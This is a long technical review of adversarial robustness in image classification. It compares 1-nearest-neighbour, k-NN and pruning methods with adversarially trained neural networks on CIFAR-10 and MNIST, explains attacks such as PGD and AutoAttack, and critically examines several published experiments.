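# Nearest-neighbour and other non-deep classifiers as robust alternatives to neural networks, and hybrids of the two

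## Adversarial examples and the classifiers compared

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or a record of network traffic, to one of a fixed set of classes. The most accurate image classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of arithmetic whose settings, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, carefully chosen change to an image can make these networks misclassify it, even when a person would hardly notice the change. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and a classifier that still classifies correctly despite such changes is called robust.

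Nearest neighbour, the simplest of the older classifiers without deep layers, stores its training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. On photographs, these older classifiers make far more mistakes than deep networks. But a small change to an input can only move it a small distance, so a classifier that works by distance might be harder to fool. Researchers have tested that idea, and have also tried to build distance-based steps into networks, hoping to make them more robust while keeping their accuracy.

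### Measuring a small change

Whether a change counts as small depends on how it is measured. Suppose an attacker changes the brightness of a three-pixel grey image from 100, 150 and 200, on a scale from 0 to 255, to 103, 146 and 200. The differences are 3, −4 and 0. The ℓ2 norm of this change is its straight-line length, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference in absolute value, here 4. The attack radius, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. It has to be stated with its norm, because an attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 4 may shift all three pixels by 4, which is an ℓ2 change of about 6.9.

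The discrepancy grows with the size of the image. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. The standard ℓ∞ test lets an attacker change each number by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Papers write this radius as 8/255 because they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. Such a change can have an ℓ2 length of up to √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, whereas the standard ℓ2 test on the same photographs allows only 0.5.

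Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, give the usual definitions of the two scores that any comparison needs. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier f gets right. Robust accuracy, for N test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, is

(1/N) · Σᵢ min over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of [ f(xᵢ + v) = yᵢ ]

The square bracket equals 1 when the classifier outputs the true label and 0 otherwise, and the minimum is taken over all changes v within the radius. An image therefore counts as misclassified if any change in that region makes the classifier output a wrong label. Hagai and Weiss illustrate this with four points and two straight lines that each separate the classes perfectly. One of the lines cuts through the circle of radius ε around one point, so its clean accuracy is 100% but its robust accuracy is 75%.

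Researchers can't try every v, so in practice they run attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a better attack might succeed where others failed. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and much of the dispute in this field is about how far below that limit the true value is.

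### Nearest neighbours, kernels and trees

The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, or 1-NN, finds the training example closest to the input, usually in ℓ2 distance, and outputs its label. The k-NN classifier finds the k closest examples and outputs their most common label. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the training set has four examples: a dog at (1, 0), cats at (0, 2) and (−2, 1), and a second dog at (5, 5). For an input at (0, 0), the distances to these examples are 1, 2, about 2.2 and about 7.1. The 1-NN classifier outputs "dog", but with k = 3 the output is "cat" because two of the three closest examples are cats. Both classifiers can work on raw pixels or on features, which are the numbers a neural network computes from the image in its inner layers.

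A kernel machine scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to stored training examples, computed with a fixed formula called the kernel. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of threshold tests to single measurements of the input.

### How an attack finds its change

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) makes the usual distinction between white-box attackers, who have full access to the model's internals, and black-box attackers, who can typically only send inputs and look at the outputs. A black-box attacker can also train or download a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it, and try them on the real target. This is called a transferred attack, and it often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. All of these attackers alter inputs to a finished classifier, whereas in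 poisoning the attacker tampers with the training examples before the classifier exists.

The standard white-box attacks run the machinery of training backwards. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The attack holds the weights still and adjusts the image to raise the loss. It computes the gradient, which lists for each pixel how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter, and then updates the change δ by the rule

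δ ← proj( δ + α · sign(gradient) )

Here α is the step size, "sign" keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, and "proj" trims any change beyond the radius. If the gradient for the three-pixel image is (0.2, −0.7, 0.1) and the step size is 2, the first step adds (2, −2, 2) and the image becomes (102, 148, 202). If the directions stay the same, four steps change each pixel by 8, and with a radius of 8 the projection undoes the fifth step.

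The fast gradient sign method takes one such step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps of 2/255 to train its networks and forty steps for quick measurements. For final scores it used AutoAttack, a stronger and slower suite of attacks that is now the common standard.

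AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size; one moves the image away from its true class, and the other moves it towards a particular wrong class. FAB searches for the smallest change that reaches a wrong class. Square uses no gradients; it tries random square patches of colour and keeps those that help. An image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands all four attacks. Relying on any one of them can be misleading. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), one face-recognition network, trained with a privacy method called MID, had 95.0% clean accuracy. At radius 0.031, Square alone reduced this only to 88.8%, while the gradient attacks reduced it to 0.9% and all four together reduced it to zero.

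### When a failed attack proves nothing

PGD uses the gradient to choose its direction, but a 1-NN classifier's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. If the input in the cat-and-dog example moves from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), the closest example is still the same dog and the output does not change. A researcher who ran only PGD would record a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy, whatever the true robust accuracy was. Decision trees pose the same problem because they use threshold tests.

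This is called gradient masking, where the classifier looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack, although adversarial examples still exist. It also occurs in neural networks, by design or by accident. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes defences that break the gradient with a non-differentiable or numerically unstable step, add randomness, or chain so many network evaluations together that the gradient explodes or vanishes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that had been presented at one leading conference as secure against white-box attacks, but without a proof. It found that seven relied on such effects, and it described attack techniques to get around each kind.

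A white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has and more, so a black-box attack should never do better. If it does, the white-box attack was probably broken, and *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats this pattern as a strong indication of masking. For example, one entry on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, is a network with an unusual block (a "neural ODE"). AutoAttack put its robust accuracy at 71.28%, but examples transferred from the ordinary adversarially trained network it was based on lowered the figure to 64.20%.

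The more general remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence under test. Often the attack replaces the step that interferes with gradients by a smooth approximation, computes adversarial examples, and then tries them on the real classifier. For example, a network with MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's features, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an adaptive attack, which is lower than the same network's score without the add-on. The drop was only about two points, but for a classifier with no gradients, an adaptive attack can remove nearly all of the measured robustness.

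In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only models that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying. They argue that models outside these limits, except those that come with proofs, often just make gradient attacks harder. A plain 1-NN classifier or a tree ensemble would not qualify under these rules. So there is no ready-made ranking that includes both non-deep methods and networks, and each comparison between them is only as reliable as the attack chosen for the non-deep side.

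### Adversarial training and certificates

The most successful defence for networks is adversarial training, which puts adversarial examples into the training process itself. In its basic form it looks for weights that solve

min over weights of the average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ), y )

where L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately for every batch of training images. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the results. With ten attack steps per image, Bartoldson and colleagues calculate, a round of training costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one.

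A widely used variant, TRADES, separates being right from being steady. It minimises

L( f(x), y ) + β · L( f(x), f(x′) )

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's output on the clean image with its output on x′, the altered image within the radius that a PGD search finds to change the output most. The weight β sets how much the second term counts. A larger β should raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy, but the gain in robust accuracy does not always follow. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 3 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 94.35% and robust accuracy rose by less than a tenth of a point. Beyond 3, both fell.

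Adversarial training gives no guarantee of robustness, because the only evidence for it is that the attacks tried so far have failed. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters a given prediction, so no future attack within that limit can overturn it. One way to obtain certificates is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and outputs the class that the classifier predicts most often. 1-NN has a much simpler certificate, which follows from the distances to the nearest examples. For deep networks, certificates have come with a large loss of accuracy. A 2020 network on RobustBench, trained to be provably robust, has a clean accuracy of only 44.73% on CIFAR-10. Its proved robust accuracy is 32.24%, and attacks bring its accuracy down to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. The true robust accuracy of the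 leading networks on RobustBench is not known this precisely.

### Where adversarially trained networks stand

The figures below are RobustBench's for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, each with the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
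| TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Trained for provable robustness (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| Top entry as of April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top entry is the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024, partly on 300 million synthetic images. Wu and colleagues reported a somewhat better result in 2025 with a vision transformer, a different network design. It reached 95.76% accuracy on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack, but the leaderboard did not list it.

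These clean accuracies are lower than what ordinary training can achieve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with the best ordinary model on record, which classifies 99.50% of the test images correctly. The robust networks were 12 points less accurate on average. Part of that gap reflects older or smaller designs, and the average gap was 7.6 points against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. At the top of the leaderboard, the gap to the best ordinary model is still almost 6 points.

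Robust accuracy at this radius should probably be judged against a ceiling near 90% rather than 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power they used. Three members of the team then tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network, which had a robust accuracy of 74%, and they also did poorly. Some of the images no longer looked like their labels. If people got all the other images right, their average score would be about 90.5%, though this estimate rests on a very small sample of three colleagues.

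Non-deep classifiers are much less accurate than networks on raw photographs. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) puts the clean accuracy of k-NN on CIFAR-10 at around 35%. Even an early adversarially trained network could reach 50% on images under attack. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so k-NN would do worse on this task even if no attack ever changed its predictions. It can compete only on easier tasks, against other kinds of attack, or with help from a network. The remaining questions are whether nearest-neighbour classifiers, kernel machines and tree ensembles are more robust than networks when the attacks on them are equally good, and whether that robustness survives when a network is added to improve their accuracy.

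## One nearest neighbour on raw pixels against adversarially trained networks

Hagai and Weiss ran the most direct test of the distance idea by comparing 1-NN on raw pixels with adversarially trained networks. 1-NN has an unusual advantage in that its robustness can be measured without relying on attacks. A short proof gives a lower bound on how far an attacker must move an image to change the output, and an algorithm can find the exact minimum, so no better attack could succeed with a smaller change. Hagai and Weiss conclude that adversarial training still falls short of 1-NN's robustness. Their theory is sound, but their experiments support a much narrower claim.

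### The margin certificate

Let a be the ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest training example of the right class, and let b be the distance to the nearest example of any other class. Suppose b = a + δ with δ > 0, so 1-NN classifies the input correctly. If an attacker adds a perturbation v with ‖v‖ < δ/2, then by the triangle inequality the input's distance to each training example changes by at most ‖v‖. The nearest right-class example is then less than a + δ/2 away, and every example of another class is more than a + δ/2 away, so 1-NN still classifies the input correctly.

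If the two distances are 3 and 5, for instance, δ is 2 and no change shorter than 1 can alter the predicted class. The certificate takes almost no extra computation, because 1-NN computes these distances anyway.

The true limit may be larger. With only those two training examples, the output switches at the plane halfway between them, called their bisector. If D is the distance between the two examples, the input lies (b² − a²)/(2D) from that plane. For distances of 3 and 5 this is (25 − 9)/(2D), or 8/D. The limit is 2 when D = 4, and exactly 1 when D = 8, where the input is on the straight line between the two examples. The certificate does not depend on D, so it must hold for the largest possible D, which is a + b. Substituting that into the formula gives the certificate, (b − a)/2.

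Touza (2026), in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, proves a version for distances that are learned from data and weight the measurements differently in different regions. The condition becomes 2κ‖v‖ < b − a, where κ limits how fast the learned distance can change as the input moves. For ordinary ℓ2 distance κ is 1, but with the constants in Touza's experiments it exceeds 2,000, so the guarantee covers only very small changes to the input.

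The ordinary certificate also covers other norms. If an attacker may change each of N pixel values by up to ε, the whole change has an ℓ2 length of at most √N × ε, so an ℓ2 certificate of that size also rules out the ℓ∞ attack. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and the standard radius of 8/255, this length is the 1.74 computed earlier, so the margin δ must exceed 3.48. Hagai and Weiss see the main advantage of 1-NN as the protection a large enough margin gives against all kinds of change, since adversarial training prepares a network for only one.

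### Are the classes far enough apart?

For a training image, a is zero because 1-NN has stored the image itself. The margin is then the distance to the nearest image of another class, which is at least the separation between the two classes. So 1-NN still classifies every training image correctly after any perturbation smaller than half that separation. Hagai and Weiss extend this result to new images by letting the training set grow without limit, so that every test image eventually has a stored near-copy with the same label.

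Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs in nine broad classes). The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance they found between images of different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

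| Dataset | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack radius, so an attacker cannot turn two images of different classes into the same image. The exceptions in SVHN were one image that appeared twice with different labels and another that was mostly noise. Yang and colleagues removed these three examples, out of 73,257, before computing the distance, and Restricted ImageNet needed similar cleaning.

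But 1-NN as Hagai and Weiss use it works by ℓ2 distance, so it needs separation in ℓ2. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured that too. Across the pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the smallest distance between training images ranges from 2.83 to 6.96, with an average of 5.06. Robustness at radius 1.74 requires a distance of twice that, 3.48. The average is above this threshold, but the closest pair of classes is below it. A change of just over 1.42 is enough to flip the classification of either of the two closest images in that pair. This matters little, since two failures among 10,000 training images would disappear when the result is rounded.

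The larger difficulty concerns new images. Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. Their classifier scores each class by the input's distance to the closest image that the class could possibly contain, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. A cat photograph scores 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. A change of length below r moves each score by less than 1, so "cat" stays lowest.

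This looks like 1-NN, but Yang and colleagues point out that the two differ on any finite sample. The construction needs the distance to every possible cat photograph, and 1-NN has only the ones in its training set. The gap between the two is large on photographs. Park and colleagues ran 1-NN on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ distance. The classes are almost seven times the attack radius apart in that distance, but 1-NN classified only 18.23% of the unaltered test images correctly.

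Separation between classes therefore does little for a test image unless a stored example of its own class is nearby, and photographs of cats differ a great deal from one another pixel by pixel. Park and colleagues propose an extra condition under which 1-NN never errs: the greatest distance within each class must be smaller than the gap between classes. CIFAR-10 fails this by a wide margin, as every class contains images more than 46 apart in ℓ2. MNIST fails it too, with a greatest distance of at least 13.9 within each class and gaps of at most 5.5, yet 1-NN still classifies 96.92% of the digits correctly. The condition is stricter than necessary because 1-NN depends on the distance to the nearest example of the right class, not the farthest.

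Class separation is also a poor guide for training networks. If its theory carried over directly, *Utilizing Class Separation Distance* would suggest a training radius close to the limit set by that separation.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), however, overall accuracy was highest at less than a fifth of that limit.

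### Computing the exact robustness of 1-NN

The bisector formula is exact for two training examples. With thousands of them, an attacker who wants to give an input the label of a particular dog image has to move it closer to that image than to every cat image. The region closest to one training example is called its Voronoi cell. The smallest successful change is the distance from the input to the nearest cell with a wrong label.

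These cells suggest why 1-NN might resist attack. Suppose the images of a class lie on a thin surface in pixel space, and the training examples cover that surface densely. The cells then stretch away from the surface, as *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains, so an image that an attacker pushes off the surface tends to stay in the same cell. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) concludes that 1-NN is robust when each point's label is certain, which excludes overlapping classes.

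Moving the input straight towards the nearest dog image does not generally find the smallest change. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, show that the straight path can be arbitrarily longer than the best one, because the nearest point of a cell may lie off to one side, where several bisectors meet. For an input x and each wrong-label example xⱼ, they instead solve

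minimise ½‖v‖² subject to ‖x + v − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖x + v − xᵢ‖² for every right-class example xᵢ

The term ‖v‖² appears on both sides of each constraint and cancels, so the constraints are linear and the problem is a convex quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently. The shortest v over all the wrong-label examples is the exact answer. For the usual kinds of neural network and for tree ensembles, the same problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently.

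Each of these programs has a dual, which is a maximisation problem. Any v that satisfies the original constraints is a working attack, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a lower limit on the change an attacker needs. At the optimum, the size of the attack equals this limit. One dual solution that takes very little compute uses a single right-class example for each wrong-label example, and its limit is the bisector distance from before. Wang and colleagues use these limits to skip programs that cannot contain the minimum. About 54,000 training examples have a different label from a given MNIST image, but on average they had to solve only 2.53 programs per image.

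On 100 correctly classified MNIST images, the smallest successful ℓ2 change averaged 1.491. The quickly computed lower bound averaged 1.370, and the changes found by the straight-line attack averaged 1.851, which overstates 1-NN's robustness by about a quarter. For ℓ∞ changes the programs become linear, and Wang and colleagues found that 1-NN misclassifies 27.06% of digits at radius 0.1. A small neural network, evidently without adversarial training, had an error of 81.68% under attack.

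*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that searches outwards from the input instead. It keeps a list of the walls between cells, sorted by distance, and repeatedly crosses the nearest one. The search ends when that wall leads into a cell with a wrong label, because every closer wall has already been ruled out. If time runs out first, the distance to the last wall taken from the list is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

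For larger k, each cell belongs to a set of k training examples. With 10,000 examples, there are 10,000 cells for k = 1 but about 167 billion possible sets for k = 3. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore use shortcuts for k above 1, which means they can't guarantee finding the smallest change. They still found changes up to 25% smaller on average than the best earlier attack, though their method sometimes took ten times as long to run. In practice, exact figures are available for 1-NN, but those for larger k are estimates that a better attack could lower.

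### The two-class experiments

Hagai and Weiss treated each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, such as dog and frog, as a separate problem. They did the same with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. Each dataset has ten classes and therefore 45 pairs, which made 135 problems in total. All the networks used ResNet-18, a common design.

They trained TRADES in three ways. First, they used the recommended settings. Second, they tried many settings on each problem, 600 for CIFAR-10, and kept the one with the best ℓ∞ robust accuracy. Third, in TRADES-Both, they searched for an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ adversarial example at each training step. They tested the networks mainly with one of the two PGD attacks in AutoAttack, whereas they describe the robust accuracy of 1-NN as exact.

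The ℓ∞ radius was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for the other two datasets. Hagai and Weiss set the ℓ2 radius to the ℓ2 length of a change that shifts every pixel value by the full ℓ∞ radius, which gives 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and 8.4 for the others. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 45 pairs. The last row shows the accuracy of a classifier that gives every image the same label, and is not from Hagai and Weiss.

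| Classifier | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | MNIST clean | MNIST ℓ2 | MNIST ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 75.1 | 53.0 | 58.8 | 99.6 | 85.4 | 79.4 |
| Ordinary network | 86.0 | 13.5 | 32.5 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| TRADES, recommended | 95.2 | 14.1 | 58.5 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 89.0 |
| TRADES, tuned per problem | 92.7 | 27.9 | 73.4 | 99.9 | 0.7 | 97.1 |
| TRADES-Both | 94.4 | 28.6 | 72.6 | 99.0 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
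| Same label every time | 50 | 50 | 50 | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 |

Tuned TRADES does better under the ℓ∞ attack it was trained to resist, while 1-NN does better under the ℓ2 attack. Fashion-MNIST shows the same pattern. Under ℓ2, 1-NN scores 71.2% and tuned TRADES 2.1%, and under ℓ∞ they score 72.7% and 79.1%. When Hagai and Weiss average the two norms, 1-NN comes out ahead in every case, including CIFAR-10, where it averages 55.8% and tuned TRADES 50.6%.

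1-NN is also much faster. On one CIFAR-10 pair, TRADES took 7,468 seconds to train, while building the search index for 1-NN took 0.34 seconds. 1-NN classified an image in about a ninth of the time the network took. Hagai and Weiss add that TRADES is about 75 times slower than standard training, but the run behind that figure stopped early, after 20 passes through the data, so the ratio overstates how much adversarial training itself slows training.

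### How much depends on the ℓ2 radius

The ℓ2 attack is much stronger than the ℓ∞ attack the networks trained for, although Hagai and Weiss describe it as only slightly different. Its radius of 1.74 permits every change that the ℓ∞ attacker could make, plus many others. For example, an attacker could turn a single pixel from black to white, since changing three colour values by 1 each gives a length of √3, or about 1.73. Alternatively, the attacker could shift 100 colour values by 44 out of 255 each, more than five times the ℓ∞ limit. The radius is also about three and a half times the 0.5 used in the standard ℓ2 test.

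The test is still reasonable, because a good classifier should withstand changes that leave a photograph recognisable, and Hagai and Weiss checked by eye that these changes do so for CIFAR-10. Their result shows that robustness to one kind of change carries over poorly to a larger set of changes. But they report no scores at 0.5, where the networks would have done better.

The row for a single repeated label is a baseline for the CIFAR-10 result. A program that labels every image "dog" gets half of a dog-and-frog test right, and no attack can change that because the program ignores the image. At radius 1.74, 1-NN beats this baseline by only three points, which is weak evidence that 1-NN is robust. The networks score far below the baseline, and tuned TRADES roughly matches it on the average of the two norms.

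Averaging the norms is an odd choice as well. Every change allowed under the ℓ∞ limit is also allowed under the ℓ2 limit, so the accuracy against both together is the ℓ2 accuracy. By that measure, 1-NN's lead over TRADES-Both would grow to 53.0% against 28.6%. On ℓ∞ alone, tuned TRADES leads by almost 15 points. Which method is more robust therefore depends on whether 1.74 is the right ℓ2 radius.

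### The MNIST figures do not fit together

On MNIST the ℓ2 radius of 8.4 is hard to justify. It lets an attacker turn 70 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white, which could add a whole stroke to a digit. The closest training images of different digits are between 2.4 and 5.5 apart, depending on the pair of digits, so an attacker could turn some images into genuine examples of another class. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* describes this general problem with large radii and proposes confining the attacker to the image's own Voronoi cell, but that rule makes a nearest-neighbour classifier, by construction, the most robust one possible on the training data.

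1-NN's reported scores at this radius are also inconsistent. Its robust accuracy is 85.4% in ℓ2 and 79.4% in ℓ∞, but the ℓ2 attacker can make every change available to the ℓ∞ attacker, so the exact ℓ2 accuracy cannot be higher on the same images. Hagai and Weiss used 100 test images per pair, and even if they drew different images for each norm, a six-point gap over 45 pairs is too large to be due to chance.

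An attack by Wang and colleagues also suggests that this score is too high. On the digits 0 and 8, it fooled 1-NN with changes that averaged 2.494 in length. At most 30% of the images can therefore need a change of 8.4 or more, because a larger share would by itself raise the average above 2.494. That is very hard to reconcile with an overall robust accuracy of 85%. A different scaling of the pixel values could explain part of this disagreement, but not why the ℓ2 score is above the ℓ∞ score. The most likely explanation is that the computation for 1-NN missed some successful attacks. If so, the CIFAR-10 scores for 1-NN may also be too high, and a small error could erase its three-point lead.

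### Were the networks strong opponents?

The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks' robust accuracy of 32.5% in ℓ∞ is also oddly high. When Park and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 at the same radius with 20 steps of PGD, it scored 0%. Their network had ten classes, and a two-class network is somewhat harder to fool because there is only one wrong label, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

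The attack may have been too weak. An extremely confident network has a loss close to zero and almost no gradient, which can stall an attack that follows the loss. In that case the TRADES scores might also be too high, and a better attack would make 1-NN compare more favourably. Alternatively, training may have gone badly. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, yet the ordinary networks had a clean accuracy of 86.0%, below the 95.2% of TRADES with recommended settings. A network that leans towards one label would show both poor clean accuracy and surprising robustness. Running all four AutoAttack attacks and reporting the accuracy for each label would settle which explanation is right.

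Better networks were available in any case. Each two-class network was trained on only 10,000 photographs, but one could instead take a ten-class network from RobustBench and compare only its outputs for the two classes in question, such as "dog" and "frog". If the network picks the correct class out of all ten, it also picks it over any single alternative, so its average over the 45 pairs would be at least as high as its ten-class score. The leading network's ten-class score in ℓ∞ is 73.71%, slightly above tuned TRADES, and its two-class average would probably be a good deal higher.

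Hagai and Weiss tested 69 networks from RobustBench, all of those then available for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞. 1-NN had higher robust accuracy than almost all of them under the larger ℓ2 attack. It also outperformed them in ℓ∞ on the training images, but it stores those images. On new photographs from the ten classes, its robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy of about 35%. All 69 networks had been trained against ℓ∞ changes, and networks from RobustBench's separate ℓ2 leaderboard would have been the natural comparison for an ℓ2 test.

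TRADES-Both was meant to address this objection, and on CIFAR-10 it barely differs from tuned TRADES. On MNIST it fails, with 3.6% in ℓ2 and 5.8% in ℓ∞, although ordinary TRADES reaches 97.1% in ℓ∞. The radius of 8.4 probably explains the failure. The network is trained to give similar outputs for an image and anything within that distance, which can include real images of the other digit. A network that did this could not tell the digits apart.

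*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) gives a stronger way to train against several norms. At each stage of the attack, the method computes a step for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most, so the network trains against the worst mixture. On ten-class CIFAR-10, the network classified a little under half of the test images correctly when the attacker could choose between an ℓ∞ change of 0.03, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 and an ℓ1 change of 12 (the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the individual changes). Those radii are too small to show how such a network would fare at 1.74.

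## Nearest neighbours when classes overlap

A wide gap between classes protects 1-NN, but many datasets have no such gap. Two patients with almost identical measurements can have different diagnoses, and a carelessly written 1 can look like a 7. Where classes overlap, the training set has examples of both classes in the same region, and an attacker only has to move an input until its nearest neighbour is one with the wrong label.

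### Three sources of fragility

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, distinguish three reasons why a classifier may be easy to fool. The first is the data distribution itself, in which case the classifier stays fragile however many training examples it has. The second is having too few examples, in which case collecting more would help. The third is the training algorithm, in which case a different one would be more robust on the same data.

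For k-NN, the answer depends on k. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x is a cat rather than a dog. The Bayes optimal classifier outputs "cat" when η(x) is at least 1/2 and "dog" otherwise, and no classifier has a higher clean accuracy. If η is 0.9 throughout some region, the Bayes optimal classifier always outputs "cat" there. It is right 90% of the time, and changing an input without leaving the region does not change the output.

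1-NN copies the label of the nearest stored example, which is "dog" a tenth of the time. Its output matches the true label with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, so its clean accuracy is still respectable. But extra data makes 1-NN more fragile here, because as the training set grows, there is soon an example labelled "dog" very close to any input in the region.

Voting among a few neighbours only delays this. Wang and colleagues prove it by drawing many small, separate balls near the input, each containing at least k training examples. With k = 3, the chance that the three examples closest to the centre of a given ball are all dogs is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Among 5,000 such balls, the chance that at least one has three dogs closest to its centre is over 99%. With enough training data, 5,000 balls fit within any distance of the input, however short. The smallest successful change therefore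 shrinks to zero for every fixed k, wherever both labels occur and η varies continuously.

### How many neighbours would be enough

If k grows with the training set, k-NN can become as robust as the Bayes optimal classifier. Wang and colleagues prove this for k of order √(dn log n), where d is the number of measurements per input and n is the number of training examples. With k this large, every ball containing k training examples very likely has close to the expected mix of labels, so an attacker has no unrepresentative region to exploit. A much smaller k is enough for good accuracy on unperturbed inputs, because a few unrepresentative regions hardly affect the average.

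For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and n is 50,000, so k is √(3072 × 50,000 × ln 50,000), or about 41,000, ignoring constants. Each vote would include 82% of the training images, so the result would depend very little on the input. Reducing k to 1% of the training set would take roughly 620 million images. Wang and colleagues agree that such a k is too large to use and leave open whether a smaller one would work.

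### Deleting the examples that conflict

For practical use, they propose keeping 1-NN and removing some of its training examples. The method first looks at the labels of a large group of neighbours around each training example. The group has 157 members with 2,000 training examples and the settings they used. If more than 95% of the group share a label, that label becomes the example's confident label. The method always keeps an example if its confident label matches its own label and every training example within distance r has the same confident label. It then deletes as few of the other examples as possible so that any two remaining examples with opposite labels are more than r apart, and runs 1-NN on the rest.

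Wang and colleagues state that this protects inputs deep inside a class against changes of almost r, but the steps of their proof establish only about r/2. 1-NN switches its output halfway between two examples with different labels, so a gap of r guarantees no more than that.

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) proposes adversarial pruning, which deletes as few training examples as possible so that the remaining examples of opposite classes are at least 2r apart. It protects no examples from deletion. Any classifier can then train on the remaining examples.

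Finding the fewest deletions is a graph problem. A line joins any two training examples that have different labels and are too close together, and the task is to delete as few examples as possible so that no line remains. In any set of lines that share no examples, each line requires a separate deletion, so the size of the set is a lower limit on the number of deletions. With two classes, every line joins an example of one class to an example of the other. A classical theorem then guarantees that the largest such set, called a maximum matching, has exactly as many lines as the fewest deletions needed. A standard algorithm finds a maximum matching in time proportional to m√n for m lines and n examples.

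Take four examples on a number line: an A at 0, a B at 1, an A at 1.5 and a B at 4. With r = 0.6, opposite labels must be at least 1.2 apart. The B at 1 is too close to both A's, while the B at 4 is far enough from both. Joining each pair that is too close gives two lines that share the B at 1, so the maximum matching has one line, and deleting that B is enough. Before the deletion, an input at 1.5 had to move only 0.25 to the left to be classified as B. Afterwards, the nearest change of label is at 2.75, which is 1.25 away, but a genuine B near 1 is now misclassified.

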